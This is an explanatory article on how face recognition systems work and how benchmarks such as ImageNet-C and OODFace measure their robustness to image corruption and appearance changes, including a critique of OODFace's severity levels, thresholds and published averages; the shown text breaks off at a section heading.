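# How Face Recognition Holds Up Under Image Corruption and Changes in Appearance

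## How face recognition works and where it can fail

Face recognition software identifies the person in a picture from the face alone, or checks whether two pictures show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, airports use it to check travellers against their passport photographs, and police use it to look for a suspect among stored mugshots. Work on it began in the mid-1960s, when Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues marked facial landmarks by hand and had a computer compare the distances between them. Even then, Bledsoe complained that a face varies greatly with head position, lighting, expression and age. In the past decade, neural networks, which are programs that learn their settings from examples, have replaced those hand-made measurements. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review for US policymakers, reports that with good photographs the leading algorithms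 of 2023 found the right person in 99.9% of searches of a database of 12 million mugshots. It also reports that accuracy drops steeply when the photographer cannot control the conditions.

### From photograph to similarity score

A modern face recognition system works in stages, and a bad image can cause errors at any of them. The National Academies divide the software into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator, and the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) divides it in much the same way. Alignment, which usually comes between detection and feature extraction, fails in its own way, so it needs to be considered separately.

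The detector looks for a face and draws a rectangle around it. If it finds none, the process stops without a comparison or a score. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of face recognition under difficult conditions, reports that a commercial service from Tencent found no face in 48.9% of photographs with light random noise added, although people could still recognise the faces easily. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test on three commercial and three academic detectors in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*. They made 75 degraded copies of each of 66,662 photographs and compared each detector's rectangles on the copies with its rectangles on the original. All six detectors lost some stability, to very different degrees, and errors were more common for people who were older, darker-skinned, masculine-presenting or dimly lit. Because the reference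 was the detector's own output on the clean picture, the test measures how consistent a detector is rather than how often it is right.

To align a face, the software locates a few landmarks, typically the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. It then rotates, shifts and resizes the picture so that these points land in standard positions, often in a 112 by 112 pixel square. Blur or darkness makes the landmarks hard to locate, and if they are misplaced, the next stage receives a face that is tilted, off centre or the wrong size.

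Kim, Su and colleagues (2024), in *KeyPoint Relative Position Encoding for Face Recognition*, measured how much harm bad alignment does by itself. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, on aligned faces. On CFP-FP, a test set that pairs frontal with profile photographs, it scored 96.11% when the test faces were also aligned, but 72.81% when the same photographs were only cropped and resized. The pictures were no blurrier or darker, so the loss came from geometry. This test is harsher than daily use, where alignment fails on only some pictures. Feeding the landmark positions into the network raised the score on unaligned faces to 93.56%. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025), which describes a system for recognising people from far away, uses the same technique.

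A neural network then turns the aligned square into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the face's coordinates in an abstract space. Many open models use 512 numbers. Embeddings of the same person should be close together, and those of different people far apart. Even in a good photograph, a square this small doesn't show skin pores or single hairs. Blur or a hand across the mouth removes more detail. The network still produces an embedding, unless the developers have set it to refuse poor inputs.

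The comparator measures how close two embeddings are, often by the angle between them, and reports a similarity score. The score is not a probability, and each developer uses its own scale. The National Academies mention one that runs from 0 to 19,000. An out-of-focus picture of the right person can score as low as a sharp picture of a stranger, so a low score does not establish that two pictures show different people. Very low resolution or extreme overexposure sometimes produces a high score between two different people, and in some algorithms so do similar thick-framed glasses. Bad images can therefore cause false matches as well as missed ones.

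### The threshold and the two error rates

The operator sets a threshold, and the system treats any pair of faces that scores above it as the same person. In verification (1:1), the system makes a single comparison, for example between the face in front of a phone and the owner's stored one. *A Tale of Two Errors*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how testers measure mistakes by running many same-person and many different-person comparisons and keeping the two sets of scores separate. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold moves the false match rate down towards zero and the false non-match rate up towards 100%, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019).

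In an invented example, ten comparisons between two photos of the same person score 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80, 0.77, 0.73, 0.69, 0.62, 0.54 and 0.41. Ten comparisons between photos of different people score 0.58, 0.47, 0.39, 0.33, 0.28, 0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02. The camera then slips out of focus, which lowers every same-person score by 0.15 and leaves the different-person scores unchanged.

| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate, sharp | False non-match rate, blurred |
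|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 40% | 80% |

At the original threshold of 0.60, the system now rejects half of genuine users instead of a fifth. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 brings the rejection rate for genuine users back to a fifth, but the system then accepts one in five strangers.

Real systems run at far stricter settings. NIST suggests that a phone might let a random stranger in once in 10,000 attempts. A problem that lowers accuracy only moderately can have a much larger effect at strict settings. Kim and colleagues also tested their transformer on IJB-C, a collection of still photographs and video frames, with the threshold set to let through one different-person comparison in 10,000. It wrongly rejected about 8% of same-person comparisons when the faces were aligned and 78% when they were not.

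Identification (1:N) means searching a stored set of faces, the gallery, for the person in a new image, the probe. A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 may suit a phone, but searching 12 million faces at that rate would return about 1,200 wrong candidates, if the search amounts to 12 million separate comparisons. Operators therefore need a higher threshold, which causes more missed matches. Testers also measure errors per search. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches that return somebody when the person is not in the gallery, and the false negative identification rate is the share of searches for someone in the gallery that fail to find them.

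Criminal investigators mostly search without a threshold. Their software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces for a human to review, whether or not the right one is among them. A poor probe moves the true match down the list. In an example from the National Academies, a heavily blurred photograph was searched against 12 million others, and the two most successful algorithms ranked the right person 16th and 42nd.

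### How training separates identities

The embedding network learns from a very large number of photographs labeled with people's identities. One widely used training set, MS1MV2, has 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. For *WebFace260M*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2022) searched the web for celebrities' names and cleaned the results to produce a set of 42 million images of 2 million people. In the most common approach, the network is given an image and must pick the right identity out of all those in the training set. A formula called the loss measures how wrong its answers are, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss.

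Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, proposed the version that became a standard baseline. After a little algebra it reads:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y_i}e^{\,s\,[\cos\theta_j-\cos(\theta_{y_i}+m)]}\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $N$ is the number of images in a training batch. Image $i$ has embedding $x_i$ and identity $y_i$. For each identity $j$, the network learns a reference direction $W_j$, which acts as a kind of centre for that person. Embeddings and reference directions are scaled to length 1, so only direction counts. The angle between $x_i$ and $W_j$ is $\theta_j$, so $\theta_{y_i}$ is the angle to the correct identity. The inner sum runs over all the other identities in the training set. The constant $s$, set to 64, magnifies differences between the cosines. The margin $m$ is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees.

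The margin lowers the correct identity's score during training. Suppose an image's embedding lies 60 degrees from its own identity's direction and 80 degrees from the nearest rival's. Without the margin, the correct identity scores much higher ($\cos 60° = 0.50$ against $\cos 80° = 0.17$), the loss is practically zero, and the network has nothing more to learn from that image. With the margin, the formula treats the 60 degrees as nearly 89, so the correct identity's score falls to 0.02, below the rival's. The loss stays large until the embedding is within about 51 degrees of its own identity's direction. Over millions of images, this packs each person's embeddings into a tighter cluster and leaves clearer gaps between clusters.

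Deng and colleagues compared the loss with and without a margin. On LFW, a standard test set of celebrity photographs, adding the margin reduced the average angle between an image and the centre of its person's cluster from 34 to 28 degrees. The angle between neighbouring centres rose only from 65.6 to 66.6 degrees, so most of the gain on people outside the training set came from tighter clusters. After training, engineers discard the reference directions and keep the network, which can embed people it was not trained on.

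The formula doesn't guarantee that an unusual picture of someone will land in that person's cluster. The same researchers found that differences in pose and age widened the angles between photographs of one person, so these angles overlapped more with those between photographs of different people. Their best model scored 99.82% on LFW, 95.45% on a set of the same people with larger age gaps between photographs, and 92.08% on another set of them with more varied poses.

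### What "out of distribution" means for a face

Engineers call an image out of distribution when it differs systematically from the images a model was trained on. This depends on the training set, so a grainy frame from a ceiling camera may be out of distribution for one model but not for another. The National Academies note that developers rarely train on images from the place where the system will eventually run. An image can also be only partly out of distribution. Kim and colleagues, for instance, deliberately blurred some of their training images, as many developers do, so a blurred test face is not entirely unfamiliar to their model.

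A model may fail on an unfamiliar image because it never learned to handle that kind of picture or because the picture no longer shows enough of the face. These causes are easy to confuse, and masks probably involve both. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, Zhu and colleagues found that a model trained on MS1MV2 wrongly rejected 9.88% of same-person comparisons in ordinary photographs and 69.56% when masks were involved. Training on their own, larger dataset cut these figures to 2.98% and 42.97%, which still left a large gap between the two.

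Kang and colleagues sort the difficult conditions into two groups. Common corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog, compression and occlusion, degrade the image without anyone intending harm. Appearance variations change the face or what is worn on it, through age, expression, head pose, glasses or makeup. The division is partly a convention, since a hand in front of the eyes counts as a corruption but sunglasses count as an appearance variation.

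Adversarial perturbations are a different matter. An attacker computes a small change to the image, often too slight for a person to notice, precisely because it will make a particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the contrast in two expressions. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, and a corruption $c$ drawn from a set $C$, corruption robustness is

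$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

the chance of a right answer averaged over corruptions. Adversarial robustness is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|<b}P(f(x+\delta)=y),$$

the chance of a right answer under the worst change $\delta$ smaller than some budget $b$. Fog does not search for a model's weak point, and an attacker does. A good score on one measure therefore does not establish a good score on the other, although the two can be connected: Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence which attackers had already beaten still made a network much steadier under everyday disturbances.

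### ImageNet-C and the method of graded corruption

It is expensive to photograph the same people in fog, with a failing sensor, and again twenty years later. For general object recognition, Hendrycks and Dietterich avoided this problem by using algorithms to corrupt existing images. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, from camera noise and motion blur to snow and JPEG compression, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday pictures. Each corruption has five severity levels, so the resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, contains 75 corrupted versions of the whole set. A tester runs an already trained model on the clean images and on each corrupted version, and records how much its accuracy drops. Because the pictures are otherwise identical, the corruption must have caused the drop.

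To keep hard corruptions from dominating the score, the benchmark adds up a model's error rates over the five severities of each corruption and divides by the total for AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50, a newer one, made fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%) and also did better on corrupted ones, with an average score of 76.7 against AlexNet's 100. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found that corruption raised the error rates of the ResNets by about as much as it raised AlexNet's.

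They also asked researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, because a model trained on them could score well and still fail on other kinds. Earlier work had found that a network tuned on one kind of blur does not necessarily perform well on another.

The method has weaknesses that also apply to face recognition. It gives each corruption equal weight in the average, however common that corruption is in practice, and applies them one at a time, although a night-time camera frame may be dark, noisy and blurred at once. Severity levels are also hard to compare. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each level alters the image and found that the steps are unevenly spaced. Level 3 of one corruption may distort the image far more than level 3 of another, and two toolkits can apply "Gaussian blur"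 at different strengths for the same level. A model whose performance drops more under level 3 fog than under level 3 noise is therefore not necessarily more sensitive to fog.

Unlike in object recognition, testers of face recognition have to choose where in the pipeline to add the corruption. Corrupting the raw photograph can make the detector miss the face, misplace the landmarks or distort the embedding, and the final score combines all these failures. Corrupting the image after alignment tests only the embedding, so it misses failures that a bad photograph might cause at earlier stages in real use.

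## How the corruption and appearance benchmarks are built

Kang and colleagues built OODFace by applying the ImageNet-C method to faces. They took three public test sets, LFW, CFP-FP and YTF, and altered the photographs in 30 ways at five severity levels, which makes 150 altered versions of each set. The meaning of a score on these versions depends on details such as when the tester alters the photographs and which threshold the tester uses.

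### Three sets of photograph pairs

Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) dates from 2007 and contains 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people, mostly public figures. In the standard test, the model must decide which of 6,000 pairs of photographs show the same person, and half of them do. According to *The Labeled Faces in the Wild Database* (2015), a page from the Swiss research institute Idiap, the curators' only condition for including a face was that Viola-Jones, an early detection program, had found it. The set therefore leaves out faces that were hard to detect.

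By the time of OODFace, LFW had become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. Of the 19 open models that Kang and colleagues tested, 17 scored above 99% on the original photographs. The best four each made 10 to 15 mistakes in 6,000 pairs, and chance could produce differences that small. Corrupting the photographs makes the test difficult again, and the identity labels still apply.

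CFP (Celebrities in Frontal-Profile) covers 500 people. Its CFP-FP test has 7,000 pairs of pictures, each with one from the front and one from the side, so the test is fairly hard even without added noise.

YTF, or YouTube Faces, has 3,425 videos of 1,595 people, each 48 to 6,070 frames long. The original test compares 5,000 pairs of videos, but Kang and colleagues kept only the middle frame of each video for OODFace, so their version doesn't test how well a system can pick the sharpest frame or combine several. The people in YTF are also a subset of those in LFW, so the two datasets are not independent samples of faces.

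Any group underrepresented in the original images is also underrepresented in the altered versions. *Lightweight Test-time Adaptation for Robust Out-of-distribution Face Recognition in Web Services*, which introduces a benchmark of older Koreans, notes that existing face datasets underrepresent elderly East Asian users.

### Twenty corruptions

OODFace sorts its common corruptions into five groups:

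- Lighting and weather: brightness, contrast, saturation, fog and snow.
- Sensor: defocus blur, colour shift and pixelation.
- Movement: motion blur, zoom blur and facial distortion, which warps the face as if it had moved during the exposure.
- Data and processing: JPEG compression and five types of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse, speckle, and salt-and-pepper).
- Occlusion: random occlusion, frost on the lens, and spatter from rain or mud.

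Most of these come from a software package called imagecorruptions, which, according to the documentation of imgaug, another image-processing library, derives from the ImageNet-C code. Kang and colleagues list these settings, among others:

| Corruption | What the number controls | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation, with brightness from 0 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
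| JPEG compression | Quality setting | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Defocus blur | Radius in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Pixelation | Share of the original width kept | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Random occlusion | Share of the image covered | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| Colour shift | Largest change of hue, in degrees | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Share of pixels turned black or white | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

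Gaussian noise adds a random amount to the brightness of every pixel. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the typical change is about 20 at level 1 and 97 at level 5. Random occlusion draws ellipses of random size in random places, so at level 3 they may cover both eyes or only some cheek and hair.

### Ten appearance edits

Kang and colleagues used image generators to create the appearance variations because no simple formula can make a face look older. They created ten variations: younger and older, mouth closed and open, eyes closed and open, head turned left and right, makeup, and a combined category for glasses and a fringe.

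The benchmark uses Pivotal Tuning Inversion (PTI) to edit age, mouth and head pose. PTI finds the point in an image generator's internal space that best reproduces a photograph, then fine-tunes the generator until the copy is close. Moving the point in a suitable direction then changes one trait, such as age. To open and close the eyes, the benchmark uses GANSpace, which finds such directions by principal component analysis, a statistical method that identifies the main ways the generator's images vary. HiSD adds glasses and fringes, and BeautyGAN applies makeup. The edited faces may not resemble real people who have aged or turned their heads.

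### How the benchmark scores a model

The main score is accuracy averaged over all corruptions and severity levels:

$$Acc_{cor}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}Acc_{c,s}$$

Here $C$ is the set of 20 corruptions, and $Acc_{c,s}$ is the share of pairs that the model judges correctly under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The relative corruption error then expresses the loss as a fraction of clean accuracy:

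$$RCE=\frac{Acc_{clean}-Acc_{cor}}{Acc_{clean}}$$

For example, ShuffleNet, a small network with 1.5 million parameters, scored 99.43% on the clean LFW pairs. Under salt-and-pepper noise it scored 83.82%, 60.15%, 52.05%, 51.02% and 50.65% at the five levels, an average of 59.54%. Its average across all 20 corruptions was 88.84%, so its relative corruption error is (99.43 − 88.84) / 99.43, or 10.7%.

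Under corruption, ShuffleNet went from 34 mistakes in 6,000 pairs to an average of about 670. Its relative corruption error looks small partly because a model that can no longer tell anyone apart still scores about 50% by guessing. This caps ShuffleNet's relative corruption error at 49.7% unless it does worse than guessing. Corruption removed 21% of the 49.43 points between ShuffleNet's clean score and 50%, which is about twice its relative corruption error.

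The average also depends on which corruptions the designers included. Five of the 20 are types of noise, and ShuffleNet averaged 73.4% on those and 94.0% on the other fifteen. If the five noise scores were averaged and counted as one, ShuffleNet's overall score would be 92.7%.

Some published averages do not match the published data. For AdaFace, a model that adapts its training margin to image quality, the summary table gives 95.20% on LFW-C, the corrupted version of LFW, but the scores in the tables for the five corruption levels average 96.77%. Using the recomputed average increases AdaFace's lead over ArcFace from 0.04 points to 1.61. For appearance variations, Kang and colleagues define the same two measures, but their printed averages include the clean photographs as an eleventh condition, which slightly overstates every model's robustness. ArcFace's scores on the ten variations average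 96.55%, but the table gives 96.82%.

### What the severity levels measure

Levels 1 to 5 are meant to run from mild to extreme, but several of the alterations have no such order. The clearest case is makeup, whose five levels are Japanese, Korean, retro, flashy and smoky-eyed styles. Kang and colleagues ranked these by how much they seem to interfere with the face, yet ArcFace scored 98.97% on the first style and 98.97% on average over all five. The accessory levels are clear glasses, a fringe, reflective glasses, clear glasses with a fringe, and reflective glasses with a fringe. In a line chart of accuracy against severity for makeup or accessories, the horizontal axis would not really measure severity.

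Colour shift should leave the image unchanged at level 1, because the software picks a random hue change up to a maximum set for each level, and the level 1 maximum is zero. But the accuracy of SphereFace, an older model, fell from 98.20% to 97.62% at that level, about 35 extra mistakes. Converting the image to another colour format and back may have altered it slightly, or the code's settings may differ from the printed ones.

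YAMLE, a machine-learning library, includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code whose settings match or nearly match OODFace's for 16 of the 20 corruptions. In this code, the first two levels of "saturation" reduce the colour in a picture and the last three exaggerate it, so level 2 is almost grey and level 3 is garish. The brightness function only adds light. Kang and colleagues write that lower brightness values darken the image, but if they used this function, as seems likely from the matching settings, the benchmark contains no simple underexposure. That would be a serious gap in a test of face recognition, since dim light is a common problem for cameras.

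Even an ordinary corruption can get easier as its level rises. ArcFace's score in snow rose from 96.73% at level 2 to 97.37% at level 3, then fell to 94.15% at level 4 and rose to 95.62% at level 5. The snow function changes the size, density and blur of the flakes together, and apparently the combined changes do not always make faces harder to recognize.

The stated densities for salt-and-pepper noise are almost certainly wrong. In an image of 112 by 112 pixels, a common size for aligned faces, 0.01% is about one pixel and 0.5% is about 63. One stray pixel would hardly lower ShuffleNet's accuracy by 16 points. Kang and colleagues don't link to their toolkit's code, so readers can only check the figures indirectly. The ImageNet-C code uses the name "impulse noise" for salt-and-pepper noise, with densities from 3% to 27%. ShuffleNet scored 97.07% with impulse noise at 3%, far better than its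 83.82% with salt-and-pepper noise at a supposed 0.01%.

Judging by ArcFace's scores, the actual salt-and-pepper noise was roughly as strong as impulse noise at a density of 8% for level 1, 15% for level 2, 22% for level 3 and above 27% for the last two levels. The printed numbers may be fractions with a stray percent sign, which would make them 1% to 50%. That range is closer to the estimates, but 1% still looks too mild for the damage at level 1. *Noise-resistant network*, another study of noisy face images, used densities from 5% to 25%. The salt-and-pepper scores probably do reflect heavy noise, but nobody can reproduce them from the published settings.

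Image size also affects how severe a corruption is. The original ImageNet-C functions are designed for images of 224 by 224 pixels, according to PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*. A blur with a radius of 10 pixels spreads each point over about 9% of the width of a 224-pixel image, but over 18% of a 112-pixel face. YAMLE's version of the code uses weaker settings for small images, but a 112-pixel face is too large to get them. Its level 5 Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.38 for images of 65 pixels or more, 0.18 at 64 pixels and 0.10 at 32 or below.

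Kang and colleagues say they adjusted the levels so that people could still recognise the faces, but most of the settings are the standard ones, so it is unclear how much they changed. Researchers in other fields have found that the standard levels don't always suit their images. *WiSE-OD* (2025), a benchmark for detecting objects in infrared pictures, found level 5 too strong for one of its two datasets, whose images were already compressed, and recommends stopping at level 2 for that dataset. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of steering the internal representations of image models, leaves out level 5 because it often hides the object.

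### Alignment before corruption

Kang and colleagues ran a standard face detector, MTCNN, on the clean photographs and aligned the faces before adding the corruptions. The open models therefore never had to find a face in a noisy picture or locate the eyes through fog. This leaves out a potentially large source of error, since poor alignment alone lowered the score of Kim and colleagues' model on CFP-FP by 23 points. The three commercial services in OODFace do their own detection, so their scores include detection failures that the open models' scores leave out. Ranking the services alongside the open models would therefore be unfair to the services.

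Adding corruption after alignment shows more clearly which embedding network copes best, because alignment is held constant. It also matches how many researchers work, since they start from aligned faces (LFW's site, *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, offers several pre-aligned versions). But this order can also make the test too hard. In a real camera, noise enters before the software shrinks the photograph to a small square, and shrinking averages some of it away. For example, averaging blocks of four pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise. Noise added after shrinking keeps its full strength, so OODFace's noise scores may be too pessimistic about the embedding stage while leaving out detection failures entirely.

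### One damaged image or two

Kang and colleagues describe applying the alterations to all of LFW, not to one photograph in each pair, so both photographs in a comparison presumably have the same kind and level of damage. But at a passport gate or in a mugshot search, one of the two is usually a good photograph.

It isn't obvious whether altering both images in a pair makes matching harder than altering only one. Two blurred images contain less information than one blurred and one sharp, but shared damage can also make two pictures look alike, which makes it easier to match photos of the same person and harder to tell different people apart. The difference is clearer for the age edits. An old passport photograph is hard to match because the traveller has aged since, and if the generator makes both pictures older, the age gap between them stays about the same. The age scores would then measure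 how well models handle artificially aged faces, but would be weak evidence of how well they recognise someone twenty years later. Similarly, adding glasses to both pictures is a different test from adding them to one.

### A threshold that moves with the damage

Accuracy depends on the threshold, and testers using LFW usually choose it from the test pairs themselves. *LFW*, a dataset guide from the University of Central Florida, recommends ten-fold cross-validation. The tester splits the pairs into ten parts, finds the threshold that works best on nine of them, scores the tenth, and repeats until every part has been scored. This does little harm on clean photographs, but repeating it on every corrupted version gives the model a new threshold for each kind and level of corruption.

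Kang and colleagues report that they found the optimal threshold for each dataset when testing the commercial services. They don't say how they set it for the open models, but the usual LFW procedure would re-tune it for each dataset too. An example with invented scores shows how much re-tuning can hide. In it, noise raises every score by making all faces look more alike, while poor light lowers every score.

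| Photographs | Same-person scores | Different-person scores | Accuracy at 0.55 | Accuracy after re-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.85, 0.80, 0.76, 0.72, 0.66 | 0.42, 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 | 100% | 100% (at 0.55) |
| Noisy | 0.90, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.66, 0.61, 0.52, 0.45 | 70% | 100% (at 0.75) |
| Dim | 0.62, 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.38 | 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.10, 0.04 | 70% | 100% (at 0.34) |

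When the threshold is re-tuned for each condition, the system appears unaffected by noise or dim light. With the threshold its operator chose on clean photographs, it accepts three of five strangers when the pictures are noisy and rejects three of five genuine users when the pictures are dim. Choosing a different threshold would not fix this, because a real camera produces clean, noisy and dim pictures on the same day, and no single threshold gets more than 24 of these 30 comparisons right.

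A re-tuned score is useful for measuring whether the embeddings still contain enough information to separate people. It is closer to an upper limit on what a system could achieve than to a forecast of how it will perform. To forecast performance, a tester would fix the threshold on clean images and report the false match rate and the false non-match rate separately for each corruption. LFW is too small for this at realistic settings, because 3,000 different-person pairs are not enough to measure a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

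### Sorting damage by cause and effect

The taxonomy of image degradations by Becker and colleagues addresses two of these difficulties, the loose grouping and the uneven levels. It labels each degradation by both its cause and its visible effect. The four possible causes are the environment, the sensor and optics, the camera's processing software, and the transfer of the finished image. The eleven effects include noise, blur, compression, illumination and occlusion, and the combinations form twelve groups. Blur shows why both labels are needed. A badly focused lens, a moving subject and an overly strong smoothing filter can produce similar pictures, but they occur in different situations and need different fixes.

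OODFace's five groups mix labels for causes, such as "sensor", with labels for effects, such as "occlusion". It puts all noise under "data and processing", although Kang and colleagues themselves describe shot noise as a result of counting photons in low light, which happens in the sensor. They find that data and processing corruptions do the most harm to open models, but almost all of that harm comes from noise. JPEG compression, the most obvious processing step in the group, lowered ShuffleNet's score by less than one point. Someone who relied on the group's name might therefore overhaul their image software when they needed better lighting.

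For severity, Becker and colleagues leave each toolkit's levels alone and average the distance between the clean and damaged versions of many images:

$$\text{strength}=\frac{d(a_1,b_1)+d(a_2,b_2)+\dots+d(a_N,b_N)}{N}$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_N$ are the clean images, and $b_1$ to $b_N$ are their copies after one toolkit applies one degradation at one level. For the distance $d$, they use three measures: PSNR, which compares pixels; SSIM, which compares local structure; and LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look. They find that some degradations do not get steadily stronger as their level rises, much like the snow in OODFace.

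PSNR is easy to calculate by hand. With brightness from 0 to 1, it equals $10\log_{10}(1/MSE)$ decibels, where $MSE$ is the mean squared difference between the two images, and lower values mean more distortion. For Gaussian noise, $MSE$ is roughly the square of the standard deviation, so OODFace's five levels come to about 22, 18, 15, 12 and 8 decibels. Salt-and-pepper noise at the stated densities, on a mid-grey picture, would run from 46 decibels at level 1 to 29 at level 5. The most extreme salt-and-pepper noise would then be milder than the mildest Gaussian noise, yet ShuffleNet scored 50.65% on that salt-and-pepper level and 97.67% on that Gaussian level. The mistake would have been obvious if PSNR had been listed beside the settings.

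Becker and colleagues present the measures in their taxonomy as descriptions of distortion, not predictions of how hard a task becomes. For faces the two can differ widely. A dark ellipse over the eyes and one of the same size over a cheek may change the pixels equally but affect recognition very differently. They also tested the taxonomy on object detection, not on faces, and applied one degradation at a time. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network* (2025) depicts the common-corruption method as a diagram in which the type of corruption, its severity and the clean image together determine the result. That gives the tester full control, but in a real camera the conditions affect one another. Dim light forces a longer exposure, which adds motion blur, and stronger amplification of the signal, which makes the noise more visible.

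The scheme does not cover appearance variations. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would count a smile or a turned head as heavy distortion, even in a perfectly sharp photograph. These edits need their own scales, such as years of ageing or degrees of rotation, but OODFace does not provide either one.

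## What corruption does to open recognition models

Corruption lowered the average accuracy of all 19 open models that Kang and colleagues tested, and the size of the drop depended on the type of corruption. At the highest severity, most models still recognised faces after JPEG compression but did little better than guessing when the images were noisy. Experiments on older networks had already shown part of this pattern.

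### Experiments before OODFace

*How Image Degradations Affect Deep CNN-based Face Recognition?* (Karahan, Yıldırım and colleagues, 2016) tested how well three neural networks could identify people in degraded LFW photographs. Blur, noise and occlusion significantly reduced accuracy, but colour changes did not.

A year later, Grm, Štruc and colleagues (2017) published a larger study, *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition*. They trained the same three networks (AlexNet, VGG-Face and GoogLeNet) and a small one called SqueezeNet from scratch, all on the same 1.8 million photographs, so differences between the networks could not come from their training data. The researchers degraded only one photograph in each LFW pair.

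Blur, noise and overexposure lowered accuracy quickly. JPEG compression made almost no difference until the lowest quality setting, where each block of 8 by 8 pixels becomes a single colour. Accuracy also stayed well above 90% with more than 60% of the contrast removed. Blacking out the whole area around the eyes lowered accuracy more than blacking out any other part of the face, followed by the eyes alone, the nose and the mouth.

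No network performed best under every condition. VGG-Face performed best with noise, but its performance dropped most when the area around the eyes was missing. GoogLeNet performed worst with noise and blur, but its performance dropped least when parts of the face were missing.

### Which corruptions do the most harm

OODFace tests models from FaceNet (2015) to TopoFR (2024), so its results do not cover newer models. The table below shows the median model's accuracy on LFW-C, calculated from the scores Kang and colleagues publish for each severity level. The median on clean photographs is 99.5%, and guessing would score 50%.

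| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Worst and best model at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 95.6% | 65.1% | 55.6% | 50.5%, 79.3% |
| Reduced contrast | 99.4% | 99.1% | 57.7% | 50.3%, 98.4% |
| Shot noise | 98.8% | 86.5% | 58.8% | 51.9%, 82.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 98.9% | 90.1% | 59.4% | 52.0%, 81.2% |
| Impulse noise | 98.9% | 93.2% | 60.5% | 52.3%, 85.6% |
| Defocus blur | 99.1% | 92.0% | 67.3% | 60.5%, 84.6% |
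| Speckle noise | 99.0% | 90.2% | 70.5% | 58.2%, 90.5% |
| Fog | 98.6% | 94.4% | 73.6% | 61.6%, 82.6% |
| Motion blur | 99.3% | 97.0% | 83.8% | 75.1%, 91.8% |
| Facial distortion | 98.2% | 93.1% | 84.1% | 68.6%, 91.0% |
| Random occlusion | 98.6% | 94.4% | 87.2% | 77.1%, 97.1% |
| Frost | 98.9% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 75.5%, 94.1% |
| Spatter | 99.5% | 98.2% | 88.5% | 74.3%, 97.8% |
| Snow | 98.8% | 95.8% | 89.7% | 81.9%, 98.0% |
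| Pixelation | 99.5% | 99.1% | 96.7% | 86.9%, 99.8% |
| JPEG compression | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.6% | 91.4%, 99.2% |
| Zoom blur | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 94.4%, 99.3% |
| Saturation | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 95.4%, 99.6% |
| Brightness | 99.4% | 99.3% | 98.2% | 91.6%, 99.6% |
| Colour shift | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 96.8%, 99.8% |

JPEG compression is far less harmful than the noise that OODFace groups with it under "data and processing". Averaged over the five levels, it lowered the accuracy of 14 of the 19 models by less than one point. Kang and colleagues report a relative corruption error above 20% for the group as a whole, but their tables show an error that high for only four models: SphereFace, ShuffleNet and the two MobileNets. ArcFace's error for the group is 5.4%.

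Kang and colleagues also write that sensor corruptions, such as colour shift and defocus blur, barely reduce the accuracy of most models. This is true of colour shift, but defocus blur lowered the average accuracy of 17 models by more than 10 points. The exceptions were FaceNet, which lost 4.9 points, and AdaFace, which lost 8.1. FaceNet may have had an advantage because its usual public version takes images 160 pixels wide instead of 112. If Kang and colleagues blurred the pictures at that size, the same blur radius covered less of the face.

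Lowering contrast affects the models differently from every other corruption in the table. Level 1 removes 60% of the contrast and does no real harm, which agrees with the 2017 result. Level 3 removes 80% and still lowers the median model's accuracy by less than half a point. That accuracy then drops to 92.1% at level 4, which removes 90%, and to 57.7% at level 5, which removes 95%. AdaFace still scored 98.4% at level 5, so the washed-out pictures must contain enough information to recognise the faces, but the other models could not use it.

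### How quickly accuracy falls

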